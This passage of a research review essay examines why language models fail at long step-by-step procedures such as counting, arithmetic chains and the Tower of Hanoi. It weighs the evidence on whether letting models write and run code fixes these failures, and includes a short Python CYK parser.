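Almost all the models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That works out to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went along.

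One possible reason was the growing length of the conversation. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models made more new mistakes when the history contained more mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They judged each update against the previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make the next answer count as wrong.

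These models' errors were not independent, so pⁿ, with p as the accuracy of the first step, overestimates their success over n steps. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: these models were trained to reach correct results rather than to continue a text, and their earlier reasoning is deleted from the conversation before each turn. Removing old turns also helped models without reasoning, which fits the second reason.

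Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number of words the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, assuming a constant error rate.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
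| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not complete more than six steps, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, completed over 100. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models often fail long tasks because they make mistakes in carrying out the steps. They apply this conclusion to Apple's puzzles because the models there followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong.

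That is plausible, but an error rate from one task does not transfer reliably to another. At its rate in the table, Gemini would complete the 255 moves for eight disks 62% of the time, yet it consistently failed at that size. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi requires tracking three pegs, which may be harder than adding to a single total. If GPT-5 were as reliable at moving disks as at adding numbers, it would solve ten disks about 90% of the time. Testing GPT-5 on the puzzle would show how close it comes to that figure.

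### Arithmetic with every step written out

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, give the model a complete list of calculations instead of a general method. A short procedure looks like this:

```
S1 = x
S2 = y
S3 = S1 + S2
S4 = S3 - S2
S5 = S4 / S2
S6 = S5 * S3
S7 = S6 - S4
Return S7
```

The procedures have between 5 and 95 steps, and later steps can use values from up to seven steps earlier. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on 55,000 examples. The models ranged from ones with 1.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, and included none of the leading commercial models.

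Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. If the error rate per step were constant, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply only about 0.02% at 95. But the average combines very different results. Some models failed almost everywhere, and multiplication and division were much harder than addition and subtraction. Average accuracy over a mixture of very easy and very hard cases declines slowly, because the easy ones still succeed after the hard ones have all failed. We therefore can't tell from the average curve whether a particular model makes errors at a constant rate.

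The researchers' analysis of individual steps, which covers the ten models that usually wrote out their intermediate values, is more useful. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first mistake, but only 28% of a 95-step one. The most common first mistake was an arithmetic error, but the mix of mistakes changed as procedures got longer. Mistakes in keeping track of the procedure, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% of first mistakes in short procedures to 36.3% in long ones. Accuracy also fell when later steps could draw on values from further back.

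Responses with no usable answer made up 29% of wrong answers at 5 steps and 43% at 95. Some of these failures may come from the prompt, which contains instructions both to show every step and to output only the final answer. gpt-oss-120b showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its responses but had the highest accuracy of all the models, at 60%.

Large numbers also contributed. Some of the multiplication procedures produced results of up to 191 digits. But when all the values stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from 60% for procedures of 5 or 15 steps to 34% for those of 85 or 95.

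For seven of the ten models, between 12% and 20% of all responses had the right answer despite a wrong step. This can happen when the final value does not depend on that step, or when a rounding error is too small to matter.

The largest models did much better on some of the easier procedures. When the inputs were between 0 and 1 and each step used only recent values, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96.8% of 2,000 examples right, with procedures ranging from 5 to 95 steps. Some language models can therefore follow long procedures, although DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged only 57% over all the settings.

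### Counting identical items

In the simplest of these tests, a model must count the identical items in a row such as "a, a, a, a". In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave this task to 205 models at increasing lengths, with tools turned off. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time.

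Every model whose capacity could be determined eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Among fairly recent models, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

In Dai and Fan's measurements, models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed almost completely. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch of only a tenth of the model's capacity, or about 10 items for a model that is right half the time at 100 items. With a constant error rate, that model's accuracy would fall much more gradually, from 80% at 32 items to 20% at 232. Wrong answers were often round numbers or off by exactly 100.

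Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models gained a lot and others lost. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes are of little use when all the items look the same, because a model cannot tell which item a note such as "37 so far" refers to. Three models could handle much longer sequences in tasks where each intermediate result had a name or a place in the text. Numbering the items while copying them may not solve the problem, because the two models that had to copy the row exactly began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

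The researchers also examined the layers of six open-weight models. Beyond the point where a model stopped counting correctly, its early layers still contained a weakened signal that rose with the true number, but in the last layer the signal fell as the number rose. The early layers therefore held some information about the count that did not reach the answer.

It is unclear how much this matters outside counting. Changing the item or the separator could alter a model's capacity severalfold, and one model counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, and capacity correlates with these estimates even after accounting for general ability. But that result covers only 24 models, and Dai and Fan found it by screening 66 benchmarks. Their first version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of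 Language Model Reliability*, concluded that all the models lacked general logical ability. The revised version is more cautious and treats a link between counting and long tasks as a hypothesis.

### What causes the gap?

If the gap comes from accumulated slips, newer models should complete much longer procedures as their error rates fall, without any change in how they work. The results on adding numbers fit this well, since GPT-5 managed five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4, which requires only a small improvement in accuracy per step. But slips don't explain everything. Models without reasoning became less accurate after their own mistakes, and the counting results show a sudden failure, whereas slips would produce a gradual decline.

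A change of strategy would explain why the reasoning models wrote less on Apple's largest puzzles. On this view, a newer model will solve larger puzzles only if its training or settings make it persist with the full method, and its general ability may matter less. The evidence is mixed. Models may well abandon the full method in some cases, but they also fail when they keep going. OpenAI's o3-mini collapsed at both medium and high effort, and the two cooperating copies of Gemini failed while using many tokens. In the counting test, using far more tokens did not change the median.

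Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues instead that the architecture imposes a fixed limit. His main example is whether 9.9 is larger than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o correctly explained how to compare decimals but then said that 9.11 was larger. Zhang attributes such errors to three features of language models. The internal representation of a symbol mixes its uses in many contexts, so "9.11" may carry traces of dates or software versions. The layers that produce new values can only approximate exact operations. And training to predict the next token does not connect describing a procedure with carrying it out. He expects this gap to persist across model families and sizes until the architecture changes.

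The weak form of this prediction has held up, since even recent models make mistakes when carrying out procedures they can describe. Dai and Fan's counting results are the best evidence for it. Median counting capacity rose only 1.6-fold across the release years they covered, while the amount of text models could accept grew about 80-fold. But capacity varied about a hundredfold between models, so the limit depends heavily on training or size, not only on the basic design.

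The results for reasoning models do not fit the stronger claim that reliable execution is impossible. GPT-5's 2,176 additions and DeepSeek-V3.2's near-perfect scores on the easier arithmetic procedures both required long runs of exact steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing out each step, which rules out a general limit of this kind, at least in theory. Zhang studied models without such written reasoning and left it to future work to test whether reasoning models have the same problem. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply to the Apple study, adds that many limits critics reported for earlier models seem to have eased as models grew.

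The cause of failure probably differs between tasks. Slips account for much of the failure in long additions, and counting identical items seems to run into a limit on what a model can keep track of internally. The Tower of Hanoi is the least clear case, because Claude's early mistakes with twelve disks don't fit a constant error rate. A further test could give a model the correct position after 40 moves of an 8-disk, a 10-disk and a 12-disk puzzle and ask only for the next move. If the model did equally well on all three, the early mistakes would have to come from how it handles the puzzle as a whole rather than from individual moves. If it did worse with more disks, the difficulty of working with larger positions would explain the early mistakes without any change of strategy.

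## What changes when the model can run code

If a model fails because it makes mistakes while carrying out a procedure, having a computer carry it out should remove most of the failures. The results of Lawsen's request for a Tower of Hanoi program suggested this. But when a model is asked for a program instead of a list of moves, it expresses the method in code and a computer executes it. Either change could explain an improvement.

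### Words, simulated code and executed code

To separate the two changes, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, added a condition in between. They compared three routes to an answer:

1. The model reasons in words and may not use code.
2. The model writes a Python program, then works through it in words to predict the output.
3. A computer runs the program from route 2.

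The model carries out every step itself in routes 1 and 2, so a difference between their results would come from the form of the reasoning. Routes 2 and 3 use the same program, so a difference between their results must come from the execution.

The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and route planning, with 1,113 different problems in all. Six models attempted every problem with three random seeds, which gave 20,034 comparisons. The models were Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them were small or old by late 2026.

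Accuracy was 17.21% with words, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code. Simulated code scored 0.15 percentage points higher than words, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Executing the code added 31.47 points over simulating it, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71. All six models gained at least 23 points from execution.

In 33.08% of cases, the computer got the right answer by running a program that the model simulated wrongly. The reverse happened in 1.61% of cases, and subtracting this gives the 31.47-point gain. The models' simulations gave a wrong answer for about two thirds of the correct programs and a right answer for only about 3% of the incorrect ones.

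#### Why half the answers were still wrong

After the code was run, 51% of the answers were still wrong. The errors were very unevenly distributed. The table groups the tasks by how fast a standard algorithm's work grows with input size and gives accuracy in percent.

| Growth of the work | Problems | Words | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (arithmetic) | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
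| Logarithmic (binary search) | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Linear | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Quadratic | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| NP-hard (no fast general method known) | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| n log n, n² log n and cubic | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The most likely explanation for the zeros in the last row is a fault in the questions, the required answer format or the scoring. No model solved any problem in this group by any route, even though the group includes sorting, which Python does with a single command. The models did far better on the NP-hard problems, which should be harder. Without the 106 problems in the last row, accuracy with executed code would be about 54%, so they account for only part of the failures.

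Among the programs that failed, 70% ran normally and returned a wrong answer, with no error message. The rest contained a syntax error (9%), crashed (12%) or ran out of time (9%). A model that saw an error message could have tried to fix its program, but this experiment allowed only one attempt.

#### Did the models simulate their programs?

The comparison between routes 1 and 2 is weaker evidence than the narrow interval suggests, because a model could write a program, ignore it and solve the problem in words as before. Route 2 would then be practically the same as route 1, and equal scores would reveal little about whether code is a better form for reasoning. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly ignored their programs. Programs that return a wrong answer could provide a check, since a model that simulates such a program faithfully should give the same wrong answer.

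In another test, Tong and colleagues translated programs into prose and added the prose to the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 39.0% right from the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program and 56.5% with its own verbal reasoning. Across the models in this test, the difference between translated programs and verbal reasoning was not statistically significant. But when the researchers varied the number of worked examples given to the translator, Haiku always did worse with the translation than with its own reasoning, by 5.7 to 13.3 points. The programs or their translations may leave out something useful. Tong and colleagues also prove that code is never worse than words in a simple linear model. The proof assumes that words contain the same information as code plus irrelevant variation, which comes close to assuming the result.

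#### Newer models

Two models from 2026 attempted a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with words, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but they are based on only 330, 158 and 138 responses, presumably because the others were unusable. If every missing response counted as wrong, the scores would be 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, and executing the code would appear to hurt performance. Counted the same way, GPT-5.4 would score 50.0% with executed code, still higher than with words or simulated code. Execution therefore probably helped GPT-5.4, though much less than it helped the older models. The Opus 4.6 results are too incomplete to show whether execution helped or hurt.

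### Finding the next term of a formula

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, found a much larger benefit with newer models. Their paper first appeared in February 2026, and a later revision includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data.)

The task uses a hidden formula whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Each term multiplies a switch by a few data bits, so it equals 1 only if the switch and all of those bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the first terms and a set of examples, and has to find the next term. In the examples, the switch for the next term is 1 and the switches for all later terms are 0.

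In a small version, each term might use two of four data bits, v1 to v4, and the known term might be a1 · v1 · v2. In the first example, a1 is 1, the data bits are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the output is 0. The known term equals 1, so the unknown term must also equal 1 to make the count of 1s even, which means its two bits are among v1, v2 and v4. In the second example, a1 is 0, the data bits are 0, 1, 1, 1, and the output is 1. The known term equals 0, so the unknown term must equal 1, and its bits are among v2, v3 and v4. The unknown term must use v2 and v4, because they are the only bits that fit both examples.

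In the experiment, each term used three of 12 data bits, which gives 220 possible combinations, and the model saw 32 examples. The researchers made the problem harder by increasing the number of known terms, which they call depth. With 255 known terms, the model had to work out 255 products per example, or 8,160 in total, though about half were zero because their switch was off. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

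| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with code at 255 terms. Its score there is 88% even if these count as failures. Both models ran at high reasoning effort, so disabled reasoning does not explain their failures without tools. The paper includes no models released after these two.

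Four smaller Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern at lower depths. Without tools, even the best was close to chance with 31 known terms. When the models could run code, the two reasoning versions stayed accurate, but the two without reasoning still got worse as terms were added.

Koplow and colleagues interpret the results as evidence about out-of-distribution reasoning in general, which is a broader claim than the task supports. The formulas are new to the model, but the method is the same at every depth, and the known terms can be evaluated in any order. Adding known terms lengthens the exact calculation without requiring more new ideas. The results therefore resemble those on long additions and Turing machines, where models followed the right method until a mistake made the answer wrong.

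#### A program that the model can see but not run

A code tool does calculations for the model, leads it to think about the problem as a program, and gives it several chances to revise its answer. To test whether the last two benefits could explain the gain, Koplow and colleagues took cases in which a Qwen3 reasoning model had found the right term when given 31 known terms. They kept the whole conversation, including the working program and its output. Then they gave the model new examples for the following term, told it that it could no longer run code, and allowed one answer and three revisions.

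The 30-billion-parameter model got 0.4% right in 500 trials, and revising did not help. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.2% to 0%. Random guessing would give about 0.45%. Having a correct program therefore did not help these models when they could not run it, which agrees with the result for simulated code in the three-route experiment.

The test has a floor effect, however, because these models were already near chance without tools at this depth, and simulating the program would have required about a thousand products. A visible program might still help with five or ten known terms, where a model could work through it by hand. Koplow and colleagues did not run this test on GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8.

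With 127 known terms, one run of its code was often enough for the larger Qwen3 reasoning model, but the smaller, weaker one needed several rounds of running and correcting its program. This may partly explain why the models in the three-route experiment gained less, since they had no second attempt.

Repeated tool use can also compensate for a model's limited memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) study state space models, which are an alternative to transformers and have a fixed amount of memory. They prove that such a model cannot keep producing correct answers as the required outputs grow, even with one tool call, because everything it writes depends on that memory. Repeated access to an external memory removes this limit. With it, a model trained on sums of up to five digits could add 1,000-digit numbers. The proof does not apply to transformers, whose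 memory grows with the text.

### When a search replaces a proof

In the experiments so far, only a correct output mattered. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studies competition mathematics, where the argument matters too. It tests seven models with and without a Python tool on 1,000 problems, selected by GPT-5, for which code is useful but not sufficient. The models are GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.

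Letting the models run code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. Most of the gain came from o4-mini, which rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, and Claude Opus 4, which rose from 28.0% to 40.5%. Arithmetic errors became less common. But for nearly all the models, logic errors, unjustified assumptions and wrong strategies became more common, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

One published example shows how this happens. The problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that tried all 15 ways to form the pairs for each starting number up to some limit. It correctly found the sets starting with 1, 2 and 6, then wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

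The answer is right, but the search says nothing about numbers above the limit. A short argument would have closed the gap. If the smallest number is n, no pair has a product larger than (n + 4)(n + 5), and two other pairs cannot have products that add up to less than n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The second expression minus the first is

n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3)

which is positive whenever n is greater than 6. Only starting numbers from 1 to 6 are possible, so a program that checks those six completes the proof.

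#### How the errors were judged

GPT-5, one of the seven models, judged the errors. It read only solutions with a correct final answer and looked for four kinds of mistake: faulty logic, unsupported assumptions, a fundamentally wrong strategy, and errors in algebra or arithmetic. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe a severity rating from 1 to 5, but the prompt they published has GPT-5 answer yes or no for each kind. They show the changes only in a chart and do not compare GPT-5's labels with human ones.

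The researchers checked some solutions by hand to see whether the model had used the tool's output in place of an argument. For each model, they took the solutions that two automatic measures had marked as worse than normal and picked the ten that left out the most steps of a reference solution. They found the problem in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%). These were the most suspicious cases, so the figure does not estimate how common the problem is overall, and the automatic measures evidently raised many false alarms.

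Restricting the analysis to correct answers may also have biased it. With the tool, a model answers more problems correctly, and some of the additional answers are probably hard to prove. If the error counts include these problems, the tool could appear to make the model's arguments worse even if its arguments on the other problems did not change.

Direct comparisons gave a more mixed result. When GPT-5 compared two solutions from the same model, it chose the one written without the tool in 52.4% of cases on average. The figure was 58.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5 more often chose the solutions written with the tool for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most in accuracy. The evidence that code access weakens mathematical arguments is therefore moderate at best and depends heavily on the model.

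Instructions also seem to reduce the problem. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code output only as a hint and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the new solutions above the ordinary tool-assisted ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on examples of good and bad tool use raised the preference rate to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%.

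### A recogniser for RELIC's grammars

A program for grammar recognition avoids the gap in Gemini's argument, because the number of cases is finite and the CYK algorithm covers them all. This Python program reads a grammar in RELIC's format and fills in the table:

```python
def accepts(grammar, string):
    words, pairs = [], []
    for line in grammar.splitlines():
        left, right = line.split(" -> ")
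        right = right.split()
        if len(right) == 1:
            words.append((left, right[0].strip("'")))
        else:
            pairs.append((left, right[0], right[1]))

    s = string.split()
    n = len(s)
    table = {}
    for i in range(n):
        table[i, i + 1] = {a for a, t in words if t == s[i]}
    for length in range(2, n + 1):
        for i in range(n - length + 1):
            k = i + length
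            table[i, k] = {a for j in range(i + 1, k)
                             for a, b, c in pairs
                             if b in table[i, j] and c in table[j, k]}
    return "S" in table[0, n]
```

The first part sorts the rules into lexical and nonlexical ones. The second part runs CYK, where `table[i, k]` is the entry for the symbols between gaps i and k, and j is the split point. The code accepts `a a b b` and rejects `a b a b` when given the five-rule grammar for a's followed by the same number of b's.

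The same 20 or so lines of code work for any RELIC grammar and any string length. For a 50-symbol string and 500 nonlexical rules, the program makes at most 10.4 million checks, which should take an ordinary computer a few seconds.

#### Mistakes that remain possible

Some programming mistakes are easier to notice than others. A blank line among the rules stops this program with an error message, so the model can remove the line and try again. But if the model enters the first test string as `aabb`, without spaces, the program treats it as a single unknown symbol and returns "False" without any warning.

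A test on known strings would catch that mistake but could miss others. For example, a model's program might store the rules in a dictionary that keeps only one left-hand symbol for each right-hand side. If both NT4 and NT9 can become NT7 NT2, the second rule overwrites the first. The program would still give the right answers for `a a b b` and `a b a b`, because no two rules in the small grammar share a right-hand side. But it could wrongly reject strings with a large random grammar.

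The model may also have to copy the grammar into the program, since the program doesn't automatically have access to the prompt. A RELIC grammar can have almost 1,000 rules. If a model copied each rule correctly 99.9% of the time, it would copy all 1,000 correctly only 37% of the time. Most such mistakes would not change the answer, however. A derivation of a 50-symbol string has 99 steps, so it uses at most 99 different rules, and at this error rate the model would copy all of them correctly at least 90% of the time. Leaving out a rule can only turn a correct "yes" into a "no". Miscopying one, such as writing NT112 for NT121, removes a rule and adds another, so it can also turn a correct "no" into a "yes".

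For a "yes", the program could also print the derivation, and a person or a second program could check its steps against the original rules. A "no" has no such short proof, but a second parser that uses another algorithm would catch many programming mistakes. It would repeat any copying mistake if it used the same copied rules. Supplying the grammar as a file that the program can read would avoid copying. The second parser could be an Earley parser, which accepts any context-free grammar without conversion, according to *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers* (2026). CYK requires Chomsky normal form, so the model would first have to convert most grammars outside RELIC and could make errors in doing so.

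#### An experiment that seems to be missing

We found no study that let language models run code on grammar recognition itself, although one may exist. Petty and colleagues describe no code tool in RELIC, and Zanzotto and colleagues had models write the CYK table as text.

The formula task suggests that recent models would do well. With 255 known terms, its 32 examples contain about 8,600 binary digits. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 presumably had to copy these digits and the terms into their programs, and they still got almost every answer right. CYK is also a textbook algorithm, so the program should be no harder to write than the one for the formula task.

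Running RELIC through the three routes would test this prediction. A fourth condition could supply the grammar and string as a file, and the difference in errors between the last two conditions would show how many come from copying. Any errors that remained with the file would come from the program or from how the model used its output.

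## Whether models should be tested without tools

A model that can run a parser has little need to search for a derivation itself, so researchers disagree about what a test without code execution measures. The dispute began in June 2025 with Apple's puzzle study. Much of it concerns the Tower of Hanoi, but the same arguments apply to grammar recognition.

### The case for allowing code

A parser gives exact answers in seconds for strings that a model could hardly work through in writing. People use tools for such work too. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan writes that he almost certainly could not list 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without errors, and would write a script instead. He asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT give it a code interpreter. He thinks part of what makes intelligence general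 is noticing that a program would suit a problem better and then writing it.

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) attribute the failures in Apple's study to an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could reason but had no means to act. They gave o4-mini the River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three. Without tools, it found no valid solution and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved the five-pair puzzle, typically with a breadth-first search, which tries every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. Someone using a product with code execution would get a solution to this puzzle, so a test without tools would underrate the product.

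That argument applies only to products that include such a tool. Developers who call a model through an API have to supply one, and some do not. The argument also holds only if the tester wants the answer to the puzzle, and researchers use grammar tasks for a different reason.

### What a parser leaves untested

If a model runs a parser, its answer will probably be right, but grammar recognition is then no longer a proxy for the model's reasoning, because the parser does the searching. Petty and colleagues raise a similar concern about a milder form of help, telling the model which strategy to follow. This might improve its score, but the user would have to work out a valid strategy for every prompt. Petty and colleagues would prefer improvements that do not require this.

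The value of testing a model without tools depends on the target task. No existing program can take a 500-page grammar book and return a correct translation, or decide how a refund policy applies to a case its writers did not foresee. A program can do only part of many other tasks, including one that Petty and colleagues use to motivate RELIC. A user supplies a credit card statement and asks whether they spent more in 2025 than in an average year of the past three. A program can add up the amounts, but the model still has to decide whether a refund or a transfer counts as spending.

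Tools can also help with the bookkeeping in a task that requires judgement. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a deduction game in which some models had a table for tracking the remaining possibilities. The paper reports substantial improvements overall, but its findings on incorrect deductions are inconsistent. It says in one place that GPT-4o-mini made them at a similar rate with and without the table, and in another that they fell for both models tested, so the size of the effect is unclear. A table can store what a model has ruled out, but the model must still work out what each clue rules out. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* reports benefits across domains, including less overthinking, so tools can help with more than calculation.

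Models can also fail to use a tool when they should. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes a puzzle in which the goal is to find the shortest series of moves. The author first asked Claude how to approach such problems, and it named a suitable algorithm. Given the actual positions, it then wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution. The author says models often fail to apply a method they know unless they are first asked how to approach the problem. This is one person's experience and was not tested in a controlled comparison.

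Some models call tools badly. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that training models to reason better made them more likely to hallucinate tools, and that the attempted remedies also made the models less useful. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that can use tools to inspect images. Some called a tool without using what it returned, and others used the result but planned their calls poorly. Most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority of cases in which models used tools well. These findings may not carry over to code, but a test that only counts calls to a parser could miss calls that are poorly planned or whose results go unused.

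### Apple's reasons for excluding tools

Shojaee and colleagues addressed tool use in the revised version of their paper. They wanted to assess how models understand a problem, explore possible solutions and carry out steps, and they argue that correct answers obtained with tools would not show this.

Some defenders of tests without tools compare the model to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. This is a good reason to have some tests without tools, but the comparison fits the Tower of Hanoi poorly. Integrating by hand requires choosing a method, which reveals understanding. Moving ten disks means applying one short procedure for 1,023 moves. If a student explained the procedure correctly and then slipped at move 90, few teachers would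 conclude that the student had not understood it. The comparison suits grammar recognition better, because someone working by hand has to decide which rules to try and whether the search is complete.

Shojaee and colleagues also cite the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters and produces replies that make sense to Chinese speakers outside the room. Searle argues that the person still doesn't understand Chinese. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that a model could likewise use tools well without understanding the problem. But the person in the room carries out a procedure by hand, as a model does when it is tested without tools. If following rules correctly isn't evidence of understanding, then neither is a perfect list of 1,023 moves, so the argument is no reason to prefer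 a test without tools.

Their point about training data is stronger. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so asking a model to write one may test only its memory. Dong and colleagues had models simulate machines rather than write programs for much the same reason, although they call conventional software indispensable for practical work. Shojaee and colleagues accept that testing with tools becomes informative when no known program exists and the model has to develop one.

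Finally, they ask how anyone can expect a model to write complex code or coordinate several tools if it cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps. Experiments can test this prediction.

### Does failing by hand predict failing at programs?

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave Apple's puzzles to four models, with five attempts at each size. At the largest size (13 disks, pairs or blocks, or 13 checkers of each colour), every model failed every attempt without tools. The table shows the results at that size when the model wrote a program and a computer ran it.

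| Model | Tower of Hanoi | Checker Jumping | River Crossing | Blocks World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Models that failed a puzzle completely by hand had anywhere from no success to complete success when they used code. Of the 16 combinations of model and puzzle, seven succeeded in code at least four times and seven never did. Success by hand did not reliably predict success in code either. DeepSeek-V3 solved four of five three-block puzzles by hand, but only one of five with a program.

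Some of these figures are doubtful. Each model's program scores are identical at all six sizes tested, which suggests that each attempt produced a general program that worked at every size or at none. If so, the results amount to about five trials per puzzle, not thirty. DeepSeek-R1's success at River Crossing is also odd, because Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, and the puzzle is unsolvable with six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Either they used a larger boat or their checker accepted invalid solutions.

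They conclude from the scores of zero on Checker Jumping that models still can't do some hard reasoning tasks, even with tools. But with three checkers of each colour there are only 140 possible arrangements, so a very simple search would solve the puzzle. A misread rule or a problem with the output format seems at least as likely to explain the scores.

The Tower of Hanoi results refute the prediction for short, well-known programs, and the three-route experiment by Tong and colleagues and the formula task are further evidence against it. The prediction could still hold for large software projects because they require many more correct decisions, but a programmer can run tests and fix mistakes while working.

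Shojaee and colleagues' concern about how well models use tools has more support. Khan and colleagues also tried 20 pairs with a boat that holds four. GPT-4o decided that an exhaustive search was infeasible, wrote a program for a plausible but wrong plan, and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini also began with a wrong plan, but its program simulated the plan and showed that it failed. o4-mini then switched to a correct pattern based on moving whole pairs. With one published case per model, we can't tell how often either outcome occurs.

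Khan and colleagues accept GPT-4o's conclusion that an exhaustive search was infeasible. There are 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion) ways to place 40 people and a boat on two banks, but the pairs are interchangeable, so a program only needs to count how many pairs are together on the left, together on the right, or split in either of two ways. With the boat's position included, that leaves at most 3,542 cases, which a computer can search almost instantly. The interpreter would have run that program correctly, but the model would have had to produce it.

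### Three questions, three tests

The two sides often argue about different questions, which require different tests.

| Question | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| What can a deployed system do? | Supply the product's tools and let the model choose whether to use them | Whether the final answer is correct |
| What does the model do unaided? | Turn tools off and increase the difficulty | Accuracy, the first mistake and the length of the reasoning |
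| Does the model say so when it stops following a method? | Allow an answer such as "I did not finish" and ask how the model reached its answer | Whether its account matches its working or the record of its program |

Chan, like Khan and colleagues, is mainly concerned with deployed systems, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, is concerned with the model alone. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus calls it "truly embarrassing" that models cannot reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi when source code for it is freely available. Chan could accept this result and still deny that it limits what a system with an interpreter can do.

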